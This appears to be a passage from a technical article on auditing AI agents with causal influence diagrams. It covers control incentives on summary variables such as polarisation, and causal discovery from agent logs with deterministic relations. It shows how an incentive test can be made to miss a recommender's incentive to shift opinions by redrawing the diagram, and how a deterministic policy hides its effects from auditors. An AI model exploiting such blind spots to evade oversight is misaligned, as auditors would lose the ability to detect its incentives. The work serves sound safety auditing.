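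In the second period, she can read her balance from a bank statement or calculate it from her first-period balance, income and spending. The statement is a substitute for the three older figures together. Those figures are complements because the calculation needs all of them. If she also knows the fixed rule that determined her first-period spending from her balance and income, she can work out the spending and needs to remember only her first-period balance and income.

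## Judging incentives to control a variable defined by others

An auditor may want to know which variables an agent has reason to change, as well as which ones it needs to observe. For example, the auditor may want to know whether a recommender system gains by shifting its users' opinions. The graphical test for an incentive to change a variable is short and works well when some mechanism sets that variable. It is less reliable for a variable defined in terms of others, such as an average or a measure of disagreement, because the answer can depend on how the analyst draws the diagram.

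### The path criterion

The test for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X is whether a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, so X must be both possible and useful to control. A recommender might get more clicks if its users had started out with different opinions, but it has no incentive to control those original opinions because its posts come too late to affect them.

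To evaluate the nested counterfactual in the definition, U(X(d)), by hand:

1. Take an optimal policy and the decision it makes.
2. Work out X(d), the value X would have had under another decision d.
3. Set X to that value, keep the original decision, and recalculate the utility.
4. Compare the expected result with the original expected utility.

An agent has an incentive to control X if, under every optimal policy, setting X to the value it would take under some other decision changes the expected utility. This requires a path from the decision through X to utility, because otherwise either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. To prove that such a path also makes the incentive possible, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which every node on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision, which is 0 or 1. The only optimal decision is 1, and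 setting X to its value under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

*MONA* (2025) uses the criterion to judge a training method it proposes, which rewards each action only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval. It shows that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on states beyond the next one, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates incentives on all later states. The first result is stronger, because a path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one.

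### The polarisation example

Suppose a recommender's decision D sets the opinions of two user groups, O₁ and O₂. If D = 1, the opinions are (0, 1), and if D = 0, they are (0, 0). Polarisation P is 1 if the groups differ and 0 if they agree. An operator sets the system's utility equal to P, so the system's best decision is D = 1.

The analyst can draw the arrows into utility either from polarisation (P) or directly from the opinions. In both diagrams, arrows run from D to the opinions and from the opinions to P.

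| | Utility drawn from polarisation | Utility drawn from the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | U = P | U = 1 if O₁ ≠ O₂, otherwise 0 |
| Directed path from D through P to U | Yes | No, because no arrow leaves P |
| Utility when D = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility when D = 1 but P is set to its value under D = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instrumental control incentive on P | Yes | No |

The two diagrams give the same predictions for every intervention that anyone could carry out. Whether someone overrides the recommender or sets the opinions by other means, the predicted utility is 1 when the groups differ and 0 when they agree. The predictions differ only if P takes a value that contradicts the opinions. Step 3 of the definition gives P such a value by setting it to 0 while leaving the opinions at (0, 1). The groups would then disagree without being polarised, which is impossible by the definition of P.

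A designer could therefore make the incentive disappear by redrawing the diagram, and the system would still choose D = 1. By contrast, one remedy that Everitt and colleagues suggest for the ordinary recommender changes the reward. The system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so it no longer gains by shifting opinions.

### Does the true causal structure settle it?

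Everitt and colleagues argue that an incentive diagram must show the full causal structure of the environment. They give two diagrams that predict the same outcomes under every policy, but only one has an arrow from X to U. If X really affects U, they say, only the diagram with the arrow gives the right incentives. Both would count as causal influence diagrams under some weaker definitions.

This requirement settles many cases. Suppose posts completely determine a user's opinions. An analyst who wrongly draws the arrow into clicks from the posts instead of the opinions will miss the incentive to shift opinions, just as if she had removed opinions from the diagram. She can detect the mistake by changing the opinions some other way while keeping the posts the same, and checking whether clicks change. Reversing an arrow can cause a similar mistake. If an agent sees only the heater, and the analyst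 draws the arrow from heater to switches instead of from switches to heater, the diagram wrongly rules out a response incentive on the switches. She can find the right direction by flipping a switch.

No such experiment exists for polarisation, because anyone who changes it must change at least one opinion, and the two diagrams then make the same prediction. Asking which diagram shows the true structure doesn't help unless we can say what would make one true and the other false.

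The requirement does help if a computer also *stores* the summary, because a stored score, like the log file in the heater example, needs its own node. If the platform rewards the recommender based on a saved polarisation score, the arrow into utility should start at that score, and the system has a real incentive to control it. But the analyst can still draw the arrow into the score from either the opinions or the disagreement, so the original problem remains for the disagreement.

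### Must variables be separately settable?

Philosophers have debated a more general form of this problem. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward defends a condition called *independent fixability*, which says that variables can be causally related only if it is possible to set each one to any of its values whatever values the others take. "Possible" here means allowed by logic and definitions, as well as achievable in practical experiments. Saying hello and saying hello loudly fail the condition, because nobody can do the second without the first.

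A variable can be part of something else and still meet the condition. For example, the channels that carry ions through a nerve cell's membrane are part of that membrane, but experimenters have used a device called a voltage clamp to set the voltage across the membrane independently of the channels. Similarly, the heater and its switch meet the condition because someone can jam the heater. Polarisation and the two opinions fail it because only four of their eight combinations are possible.

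If we accept the condition, neither recommender diagram is legitimate, because both contain P and the opinions. We could remove P, but then we could no longer ask about an incentive on it. We could instead remove the opinions, leaving D → P → U, which admits the incentive. Both reduced diagrams satisfy the condition, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis and proposes several criteria for choosing.

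Baumgartner (2013), in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, examines the same difficulty for mental causes. In Woodward's earlier theory, one tests whether X causes Y by changing X while holding the other causes of Y fixed. But if a person's decision depends on her brain state, nobody can change the decision while holding the brain state fixed. Baumgartner concludes that under this theory, the decision could not cause her action. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong things fixed. In his revised theory, as Baumgartner reconstructs it, the brain state may change along with the decision, and the components of a total may change along with the total.

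Baumgartner's response closely parallels the recommender example. He compares two graphs that differ only in whether an arrow runs from the decision to the next event in the nervous system. Both graphs imply the same results for every possible experiment, yet the revised theory always selects the one with the arrow. He argues that this choice either rests on an unsupported assumption about the world or is merely a convention for drawing graphs. One could equally adopt a convention of using as few arrows as possible, which would select the other graph.

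Both conventions happen to favour the verdict that the recommender has an incentive to control polarisation. The revised theory makes P a cause of utility because changing P, and letting the opinions change with it, changes the payment. The convention of fewest arrows selects the diagram with U = P, which has one arrow into utility instead of two. But if these are only conventions, they are a poor basis for judging safety, because another convention could reverse the verdict without any change to the system.

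Baumgartner sees no difficulty when one variable is defined by others. Total cholesterol, he says, is just the sum of its components, so a claim about the total and a claim about the components describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. This seems right for polarisation too. "The system gains by making the groups differ" and "the system gains by controlling the opinions, because it is rewarded when they differ" describe one incentive. The path criterion goes wrong by treating the summary and its components as if they could vary independently.

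The wider dispute is still open. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the argument against mental causes, then propose a new way to overcome it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the claim that causal systems must be modular, which roughly means that one can vary each cause separately. If she is right, polarisation might itself affect utility, but no experiment could show it, so an auditor could not find out which diagram was correct.

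### Ambiguous manipulations

Woodward also requires that setting a summary to a given value always, or nearly always, have the same effect, however one does it. Polarisation meets this requirement as a cause of the recommender's utility, because the payment is 1 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Many variables that summarize others can be set to a given value in several ways, each with different effects. Let engagement E be a user's clicks C plus minutes M, and let welfare W be 2C − M. An engagement of 4 could mean 4 clicks and no minutes, for a welfare of 8, or no clicks and 4 minutes, for a welfare of −4. Setting engagement to 4 therefore has no definite effect on welfare.

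*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) introduced this problem with a hypothetical study of cholesterol. LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of the two is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if a treatment produces a medium total through high HDL, and 0.8 if it does so through high LDL. The rate for the whole population is about 0.48, so aiming for a medium total could make patients much better or much worse off.

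Observational data would not reveal the problem. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is about 0.61, which matches neither treatment. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial could also be misleading, because it would give a single answer with no sign that a different way of reaching the same total might have the opposite effect. They suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects or answering "can't tell".

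A manipulation can also have a definite effect on one variable but not on another. If heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, it would not matter for heart disease which kind a treatment changed, but it would matter for a second disease that depends on HDL alone. In the polarisation example, both ways of making the groups agree have the same effect on the recommender's payment, but they could have very different effects on an election.

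*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives an exact condition for a class of linear models. If the components can change in any way, an intervention on their average is well defined only if every component has the same effect per unit. If all components must shift by the same amount, the intervention is always well defined, and its effect is the average of the component effects. In the welfare example, an extra click adds 2 and an extra minute subtracts 1, so the effect of changing engagement is ambiguous if clicks and minutes can change in any way. Adding equal numbers of clicks and minutes raises welfare by 0.5 per unit of engagement.

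Ambiguity makes the incentive test even less stable. Suppose a recommender's utility is the user's welfare, and D = 1 produces 3 clicks and 2 minutes, while D = 0 produces 1 click and 2 minutes. The system chooses D = 1 and scores 4, with an engagement of 5. Under D = 0, engagement would have been 3. Because E = C + M, the analyst can write the formula for welfare in several equivalent ways, each with its own arrows:

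| Formula for welfare | Arrows into welfare from | Welfare when D = 1 but E is set to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2C − M | Clicks and minutes | 4 |
| 3C − E | Clicks and engagement | 6 |
| 2E − 3M | Engagement and minutes | 0 |

Under the first formula, the system has no incentive to control engagement. Under the second, it has an incentive and would seem to do better with lower engagement, while under the third it would seem to do worse. All three formulas describe the same recommender and give the same result for every combination of clicks and minutes.

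The meaning of do(E=3) is unclear without further detail, because we could lower engagement from 5 to 3 by removing two clicks, two minutes or one of each. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl defends interventions on obesity against a similar complaint. He says that do(obesity = x) refers to a "hypothetical, minimal intervention" that leaves everything else intact, whether or not diet or exercise could achieve the same thing. This doesn't settle what do(E=3) means, because nothing in the definition of engagement makes one of the three changes smaller than the others, and we can't lower engagement while leaving both clicks and minutes intact.

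### Causal models with constraints

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) provides a notation for specifying which change one means. Its models combine ordinary causal equations with constraints, such as E = C + M, that every possible state must satisfy. An intervention replaces the equation for a variable as usual, but the result must also satisfy the constraints.

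In an example from Beckers and colleagues, the temperature is 35 degrees Celsius, or 95 Fahrenheit, and a patient suffers heatstroke at 40 Celsius. If we set the Fahrenheit variable to 104 but the causal equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35, no state satisfies the model. Every statement about what would happen is then vacuously true, including both "the patient would have heatstroke" and "the patient would not". To avoid this, they introduce an operation, disc(·), that disconnects a variable from its causal equation. Once we disconnect the Celsius variable, the constraint between the two scales raises it to 40 and the patient has heatstroke.

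How an intervention works depends on which variables we disconnect. Suppose we want to move a point on a plane to a new horizontal position. We can slide it sideways at the same height, move it along the line joining it to the origin, or rotate it around the origin. Each method disconnects a different pair of coordinates and leaves the point in a different place. Rotation can't reach every horizontal position, because it keeps the point at the same distance from the origin.

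For the recommender with 3 clicks and 2 minutes, setting engagement to 3 now has four versions:

- **disc(M), E ← 3** keeps the 3 clicks and cuts minutes to 0, so welfare is 6.
- **disc(C), E ← 3** keeps the 2 minutes and cuts clicks to 1, so welfare is 0.
- **disc(C, M), E ← 3** allows any clicks and minutes that add up to 3, so welfare could be anywhere from −3 to 6.
- **E ← 3** alone has no solution, because the causal equations still produce an engagement of 5.

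The three formulas for welfare give the same answer for each version, since every solution satisfies E = C + M. The polarisation diagrams also give the same answer as each other if we use this operation in step 3 of the incentive test. When we set P to 0 and disconnect either opinion, the groups agree and the utility falls from 1 to 0, wherever the arrow into utility starts. We derive this extension to incentives here, since Beckers and colleagues do not analyse agents.

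With this notation, the analyst must choose how the summary changes and state her choice. An earlier framework, *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018), lists the interventions under which each constraint holds. Beckers and colleagues point out that this framework has no equivalent of disconnection, which an analyst needs here.

### Two practical rules

The best way to find out whether an agent has an incentive is usually to test the base variables together. In step 3, the analyst sets all of them to the values they would have had under the other decision, then computes the summary from them. For polarisation, the opinions become (0, 0) and the utility falls from 1 to 0 in both diagrams. For engagement, clicks and minutes become 1 and 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 0 under all three formulas. The test never needs an impossible combination of values, because the other decision would produce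 these values together.

Testing the base variables one at a time can suggest an incentive that does not exist or miss one that does. Suppose D = 1 gives opinions (0, 1) and D = 0 gives (1, 0). The groups differ either way, so the recommender cannot influence polarisation or its payment. Yet changing only one opinion to its value under the other decision would make the groups agree, so there appears to be an incentive to control each opinion. Now suppose the operator pays whenever at least one group is angry, and D = 1 angers both groups while D = 0 angers neither. Calming one group does not change the payment, so neither opinion appears to matter, but calming both reduces it to 0.

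Testing the variables together amounts to merging them into one node on the graph, whose value is the whole list of opinions. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* recommends treating measurements that belong together, such as sea temperatures across a region, in a similar way. It warns that a graph drawn between averages may not match the causal relations between the full sets of measurements.

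The joint test shows that the system gains by controlling the opinions, but not whether it gains *because* they differ. Suppose the operator instead pays 1 when the second group holds opinion 1. In the original example, the recommender can produce only (0, 0) and (0, 1), so it earns the same as before and makes the same choice, but polarisation is now a side effect. To distinguish the two schemes, the analyst needs to check a combination the system cannot yet produce, such as (1, 1), where the original scheme pays 0 and the new one pays 1. If the system later became able to win both groups over to opinion 1, it would profit from doing so only under the new scheme.

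We can accurately say that an agent has an incentive to control a summary only if all base values that share a summary value give the agent the same utility. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) states a related condition, that several variables can be replaced with one only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

The second rule, to specify how the summary changes, is more useful when the change comes from outside the agent. Suppose a regulator wants to cap the recommender's engagement at 3. No alternative decision by the agent determines clicks and minutes, so the regulator has to say whether the platform should limit viewing time, show fewer links or do some of both. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) suggests that everyday causal claims often concern summaries whose effects depend heavily on how they are changed. Dong (2022) adds in *Well-Defined Interventions and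 Causal Variable Choice* that interventions can be ambiguous for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

If the regulator cannot specify the method, she can still report a range, as Spirtes and Scheines recommend. A platform that starts at 3 clicks and 2 minutes and may only reduce them could meet the cap with welfare anywhere from 0 to 6. Welfare is now 4, so without knowing the method she cannot say whether the cap would help or harm users.

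## Learning the graph from data that contain deterministic relations

The tests in the previous sections all start from a correct graph. An auditor who cannot read an agent's code, or does not know how its environment works, may have to infer the graph from logs. Deterministic relations cause more serious errors in this case, because they can lead an algorithm that builds the graph from independences to delete arrows that represent large effects. If the graph is already correct, leaving a deterministic node unmarked only means that some independences cannot be read from the graph.

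### The PC algorithm on the heater log

The best-known algorithm of this type is PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by joining every pair of variables with an edge, and removes an edge if the two variables are independent. It then tests the remaining pairs again given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. Finally, it adds arrowheads where the independences allow only one direction. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) states that if the distribution is faithful to the true graph and every test result is correct, PC recovers the graph up to Markov equivalence, which means it can't distinguish between graphs with the same d-separations.

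Suppose we give PC a long log of the switches X, the heater Y and the room Z. All three pairs are dependent, so every edge survives the first round. In the second round, PC holds one variable fixed:

| Edge | Held fixed | What the log shows | PC's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X–Y | Z | Switch 1 still matches the heater | Keep |
| X–Z | Y | The switches add nothing about the room | Remove |
| Y–Z | X | The heater never varies | Remove |

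PC returns a graph with one edge, X–Y, and leaves the room unconnected. Removing only one of the other edges would have been harmless, because a chain would still have linked all three variables. With both removed, the graph implies that the room is independent of the heater, although they match 90% of the time. A longer log doesn't help, because both independences are real. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same chain to explain why PC fails.

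An algorithm can sometimes avoid an error because it never runs the misleading test. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a case in which two linked variables look independent only when a variable downstream of them is held fixed. The paper's algorithm has already identified that variable as downstream, so it does not hold it fixed. This does not help with the heater log, because the switches are upstream of both the heater and the room.

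PC can also find the right graph by accident. Many programs test for independence with partial correlations, which adjust only for linear relations. If the log stores the switches as a single number, 2 × switch 1 + switch 2, the heater is not a linear function of that number. The partial correlation of heater and room given the number is about 0.51, so PC keeps the edge and finds the right chain, but only because the test did not fully adjust for the switches. If switch 1 has its own column, the heater duplicates it and the partial correlation is undefined. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* gives a related example, in which two variables joined by an arrow are independent given the third, even though no entry of the covariance matrix or its inverse is zero.

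An obvious repair is to skip any test in which the variables held fixed determine one of the two being tested. That keeps the edge Y–Z, but Li and colleagues report a further problem, which Glymour identified. The variables held fixed may determine another variable that separates the pair. Suppose an agent sees only the heater and copies it, with occasional random slips. The room and the guess are independent given the heater, and therefore also given the switches, which determine the heater. If PC tests the switches first, it records that they, rather than the heater, separate the room from the guess. Its rule for arrowheads then treats the heater as a collider, and the graph shows the room and the guess both causing the heater.

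### A policy that hides its own effect

Suppose the log also records the guess D and the score U, and the trained agent always guesses the heater's state. It is right 90% of the time when it guesses "warm" and 90% of the time when it guesses "cold", so its guess and its score look unrelated. But if someone forced it to guess "warm" every time, it would be right only half the time.

PC removes the edge between guess and score in the first round, before it holds any variable fixed. It also removes the score's edges to the switches, the heater and the room, because the success rate is 0.9 for every value of each. The score ends up with no edges, even though the guess and the room determine it exactly.

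Suppose instead that the agent picks its guess uniformly at random 10% of the time. Half of those guesses match the heater anyway, so 95% of all guesses match.

| Probability of success | Always guesses the heater's state | 10% random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Given the heater and a matching guess | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Given the heater and the opposite guess | No data | 0.10 |
| Given the guess alone | 0.90 either way | 0.86 either way |
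| With the guess forced to one value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With random guesses, anyone who compares records with the same heater state can see the effect. PC still fails, because the guess alone gives no information about success, which has probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 for both guesses.

This remaining independence comes from the fair coin behind switch 1. If the switch were on 30% of the time, the partly random agent would be right about 81% of the time after guessing "warm" and 88% after "cold", and PC could detect the dependence. The agent that never explores would still be right 90% of the time after either guess. Exploration therefore solves the problem caused by a deterministic policy, but not the one caused by the fair coin.

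### The overlap condition

Learning from a log how a different policy would perform requires *overlap*, also called positivity or common support. Let π₀ be the policy that produced the log, π the new policy, and x what the agent sees. Overlap holds if π₀(a | x) > 0 whenever π(a | x) > 0, so the log contains some examples of every action the new policy might take in each situation. If overlap fails, the data contain no information about the rewards of the missing actions (*DOLCE*, 2025).

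For example, suppose the log records only the heater, the guess and the score. If the agent never explores, the real system would produce the same log as a faulty scoring program that awards a point nine times in ten, whatever the guess. Yet the guess has a large effect on the score in the real system and none under the faulty program.

Inverse propensity scoring, the standard estimator of a new policy's value, multiplies each recorded reward by π(a | x)/π₀(a | x). *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when overlap fails, the estimate is too low by exactly the reward the new policy would earn from unsupported actions. For example, the policy "always guess warm" would score 0.5. The agent that never explores guesses "warm" only when the heater is on, so the estimate from its log is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.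 The missing 0.05 is what "warm" would earn when the heater is off.

With 10% random guesses the estimator gives 0.5 on average, but each record of "warm" with the heater off now has a weight of 20, which makes the estimate noisier. How much exploration to pay for depends on how precise the answer has to be:

| Share of random guesses | Agent's success rate | Standard error for "always warm", 1,000 records |
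|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.896 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.035 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.027 |

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that uniformly random actions minimise the worst-case error when the designer knows nothing about the new policy or the rewards. Other designs do better when the designer knows something about either. For instance, recommending random items to users yields few records of the items that a personalised policy would choose.

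Real logs often lack overlap even when the policy isn't deterministic. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) mentions continuous actions, which no log can cover fully, and situations described by so many variables that few records are alike. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) treats fully deterministic logging as harder than ordinary gaps in a random policy's coverage. New actions that appear in no logged situation, such as an option to abstain that the heater agent never had, are harder still.

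Randomness elsewhere in the system can sometimes replace randomness in the policy. Tanaka and colleagues study recommenders that always show a given user the same ranking. The user still clicks on different items from one visit to the next, so the method reweights the logged data by the ratio of click probabilities instead of ranking probabilities. In their toy example, the log contains only one of the six rankings the new policy may choose, but the user had some chance of clicking on each of the three items. The method is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of being clicked in the log, and if the reward after a click doesn't depend on the other items shown. The auditor still needs a model of the users to estimate how they would click on rankings they never saw. The heater agent has no equivalent of the click, since a guess it never makes can't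 receive a score.

A log from a second agent can also add variation. If that agent always guesses "warm", the two logs together cover "heater off, guess warm", though not "heater on, guess cold". But pooling them creates a new deterministic relation, because the heater's state and the column identifying the agent together determine the guess. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) addresses a similar problem, in which known features of each dataset are functions of its label. Its algorithm first learns which of these features affect the system, then tests whether the label adds anything. It assumes that nothing in the system affects which dataset a record belongs to, which would be false if operators brought in the second agent whenever the first did badly.

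### Control systems

It is tempting to think that perfect determinism is an artificial case and that a little noise would always bring back the missing dependence. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that this fails for control systems, which act to hold some quantity at a target despite outside disturbances. Written for a thermostat, his simplest example is

dH/dt = k(T₀ − T), T = H + W

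where T is the temperature, T₀ the target, H the heating and W the effect of the weather. Heating increases for as long as the room is too cold. Kennaway fixed the target, let the disturbance vary at random and simulated 1,000 seconds:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Weather and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Weather and heating | No, only by way of temperature | −0.999 |

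In these simulations, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero. The correlations are therefore the reverse of what one would expect from the causal links. The heating rises just enough to offset cold weather, so the temperature barely changes, and its remaining variation is uncorrelated with the heating.

The first equation makes the temperature's distance from its target proportional to the heating's rate of change, and Kennaway proves that a smooth, bounded quantity has zero correlation with its own rate of change in the long run. The result therefore holds for any positive k. The measure-zero defence of faithfulness does not apply, because the zero correlation follows from the form of the equations. The correlation between weather and temperature is not exactly zero, but it shrinks as the controller improves.

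Zero correlation does not imply independence. An auditor who could measure the weather perfectly would find the missing link between heating and temperature, because the two rise and fall together when the weather is held fixed. But small measurement gaps can hide the link. When Kennaway treated a tenth of the weather's variance as unmeasured, the sum of the heating and the measured weather, which should nearly equal the temperature, had a correlation of only 0.13 with it. His systems also contain feedback loops, which PC does not allow. Drawing a separate node for each variable at each moment removes the loops, but the log entries must then be frequent enough to record the controller's reactions.

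Many useful agents are controllers. For example, a program might add servers when traffic grows to keep a website's response time constant. In its log, the number of servers rises with traffic but has almost no relation to response time. A method that relies on faithfulness would leave out the arrow from servers to response time, and so would miss the agent's incentive to control the number of servers. The more closely the agent keeps response time constant, the harder this arrow is to detect from the log. The heater agent's constant success rate is a simple example of the same problem.

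Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, agree that control systems make such cancellations very likely in practice, and propose learning the graph from interventions instead of independence tests. They assume that no hidden variable affects two recorded ones, and that setting a variable changes at least those of its children that it reaches by no other path. On the heater agent, their approach works as follows:

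1. Jam the heater on. The room and the guess change, but the score stays at 0.9 because the guess follows the heater.
2. Force the guess, and separately the room's state. Each time, average success falls to 0.5, so both affect the score.
3. Fix the guess and the room together, then jam the heater as well. The score does not change, so there is no direct arrow from heater to score.

Step 3 sets three variables at once because two separate paths lead from heater to score. In general, the method may have to set one more variable at once than the largest number of separate paths between any two variables not joined by an arrow. The number of experiments grows with the square of the number of variables. Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data because they lacked real datasets with enough interventions of this kind. It suits an auditor who can run the agent in a simulator and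 set any variable, but not one who has only a log.

### Searching for the sparsest graph

For data without interventions, the most general remedy is to score whole graphs instead of deleting edges one at a time. The score rewards fit to the data and penalises extra edges, and an exact search finds the graph with the best score. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, this search recovers the true graph up to Markov equivalence if and only if no other equivalence class satisfies the Markov condition with as few edges. This condition, called the *sparsest Markov representation* assumption, is strictly weaker than faithfulness.

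The search still fails in the heater example. No graph with a single edge satisfies the Markov condition, so the search won't leave the room unconnected. But two graphs with two edges do satisfy it: X–Y–Z, which connects the room to the heater, and Y–X–Z, which connects it to the switches. Some scores count parameters instead of edges. These would rank X–Y–Z higher, because predicting the room takes two probabilities from the heater's state and four from the switches. That ranking would be correct here, but a lower parameter count doesn't show that the heater warms the room. If Y were only an indicator light and switch 1 warmed the room through other wiring, the log would be the same and X–Y–Z would still rank higher.

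Exact search is also slow on large graphs. Li and colleagues therefore propose Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search, or DGES, which has three phases:

1. Find each *minimal deterministic cluster*, a smallest set of variables in which one is a function of the others.
2. Build a graph by adding and then deleting edges greedily, but ignore any independence that arises because the variables held fixed determine one of the pair.
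3. Run an exact search on the clusters and their neighbours, to remove the surplus edges that phase 2 leaves behind.

DGES has a guarantee for the whole graph except the arrows inside a cluster, so links between a cluster and other variables are covered. The guarantee requires the sparsest-graph assumption and no independences beyond those that d-separation and determinism produce. A variable outside the cluster must also have at least two fewer parents in the cluster than the cluster has members. For example, if V₃ = V₁ + V₂, the cluster has three members, so V₄ can have at most one parent in it. If V₄ depends on V₃ alone, any other formula for it needs two variables, so the true one is simplest. If V₄ depends on both V₂ and V₃, replacing either with V₁ gives an equally simple formula.

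The switches and the heater form a cluster of two, and the room has one parent in that cluster, so the guarantee does not apply. It also does not apply to any other exact copy, such as a shutdown flag that duplicates a button's state. In Li and colleagues' example of a two-variable cluster, phase 2 links an outside variable to both members, and phase 3 then deletes one of the two links arbitrarily.

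The simulations used clusters of at least three variables, with linear and nonlinear relations and ten random graphs per setting. They measured accuracy only on the links between clusters and other variables. DGES and exact search were generally the most accurate, and the running time of DGES grew much more slowly than that of exact search. In 4,194 drug-trial records with 32 variables, DGES found at least three clusters, one of which consisted of height, weight and body mass index.

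Their test on US census data uses 3,000 records and five variables, including annual income and a copy of it multiplied by a constant. PC links the two incomes to each other and to nothing else. DGES does better, keeping them connected to age, sex and occupation. But it attaches occupation to one income and age and sex to the other, a distinction the data cannot support. It also draws the arrow from the adjusted income to the original, although the adjusted income was calculated from the original.

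The version of DGES in the causal-learn software library has further limits for agent logs. According to its documentation, *DGES*, it skips phase 3 by default and finds clusters from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which detect only linear relations. It would miss that the guess and the room determine the score, because the score is uncorrelated with each. The default threshold is also strict, at one in a million. If a heater fails to follow its switch once in a thousand times, the smaller eigenvalue for the pair is about a thousandth of the larger, so the program would treat the heater and switch as an ordinary noisy pair.

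### Linear models with shared sources

Stronger assumptions can also make it possible to recover arrows inside a cluster. In *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), Yang, Ghassami and colleagues assume that every variable is a linear combination of earlier variables and independent random sources. A variable need not have its own source, so it can be an exact function of other variables, and two variables can share a hidden source.

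The method first estimates how much of each source each variable contains, using a technique such as independent component analysis, which typically requires non-Gaussian sources. A variable's possible parents are those whose sources form a strict subset of its own, much as in Garrabrant's definition of time order. Suppose a user's total viewing time is the sum of minutes spent on videos and minutes spent on articles, and the two vary independently. The total contains both sources and each part contains only one, so both parts are possible parents. The method then determines each part's effect on the total from the source that the other part lacks.

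This works on almost all models of the class if and only if two conditions hold. One limits which sources may feed directly into both a variable and its possible parents. The other requires every group of possible parents to contain at least as many different sources as it has members. In simulations with 5 to 10 observed variables, the algorithm recovered graphs with deterministic relations more accurately than four existing methods for linear models. The algorithm depends heavily on how well its first step separates the sources.

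Copies again fall outside the method. Each effect must contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks, and a heater fixed by a single switch has none. Yang and colleagues note that, in their model, the causal direction between two such variables cannot be inferred from observations. A technique by Daniušis, Janzing and others can sometimes infer the direction from the shape of a nonlinear function, but a copy has no such shape. The method therefore suits logs of continuous quantities such as times, amounts and balances, but not guesses or flags.

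### Scores that depend on a match

The heater agent's score is a parity relation, because it depends on whether the guess and the room match and not on either one alone. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) addresses such relations with kOMB, an algorithm for finding a variable's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the rest. kOMB looks for dependences that appear only when up to k further variables are held fixed, and adds the variables involved to the blanket as a group. With k = 1 and some random guesses in the log, it can discover that the guess and the room jointly affect the score.

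In the main test, a variable follows a function of three fair coins 90% of the time. The algorithm tries to recover each variable's blanket from 100 records. Its F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of true members it finds. When the function is parity, the score is 0.025 with k = 0, 0.050 with k = 1 and 1.000 with k = 2.

A larger k can give worse results. On Barley, a benchmark network whose variables take many values, the score fell from 0.52 with k = 1 to 0.31 with k = 2, because 5,000 records were too few for the more demanding tests. Running time rose from about one minute to more than five, while the older methods took one or two seconds.

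This approach does not help with copies. Holding the switches fixed makes the heater constant, so no further variable can reveal its link to the room, however large k is. Given a log of only the switches, heater and room, kOMB would return either the switches or the heater as the room's blanket, depending on which it tried first. More broadly, Li and colleagues point out that deterministic relations violate all the relaxed forms of faithfulness they know of. Benchmarks do not yet cover these relations. *TCD-Arena* (2026), which tests discovery methods for time series under violated assumptions, creates unfaithful data by cancelling paths and leaves deterministic and parity relations to future work.

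### Merged variables and thresholds

If no method can separate two variables, the auditor can merge them and run the independence tests on the whole group, as *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* recommends. With the switches and heater in one group, PC finds that the group and the room are dependent and has no other variable to hold fixed, so it keeps the edge between them. The auditor learns that something in the group affects the room, but can't tell from the log which variables do.

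Summaries make the tests easier, but keeping only the main pattern of variation in each of two groups misses any effect between their secondary patterns. The paper proposes scores for how well the independences among summaries match those among the full groups, and a procedure called Adag that adds detail to the summaries until the chosen score is high enough. Someone must still decide which variables to group, which is easier when the system's designers can say which columns are computed from others.

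Logs often contain flags that record whether some quantity has passed a threshold. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu et al., 2024) describes two ways in which analysing the flagged records separately can mislead when other variables in the system affect the flag. For example, suppose a platform flags sessions in which clicks plus minutes exceed 10. The flag is a collider, so clicks and minutes look related among flagged sessions even if they are independent overall.

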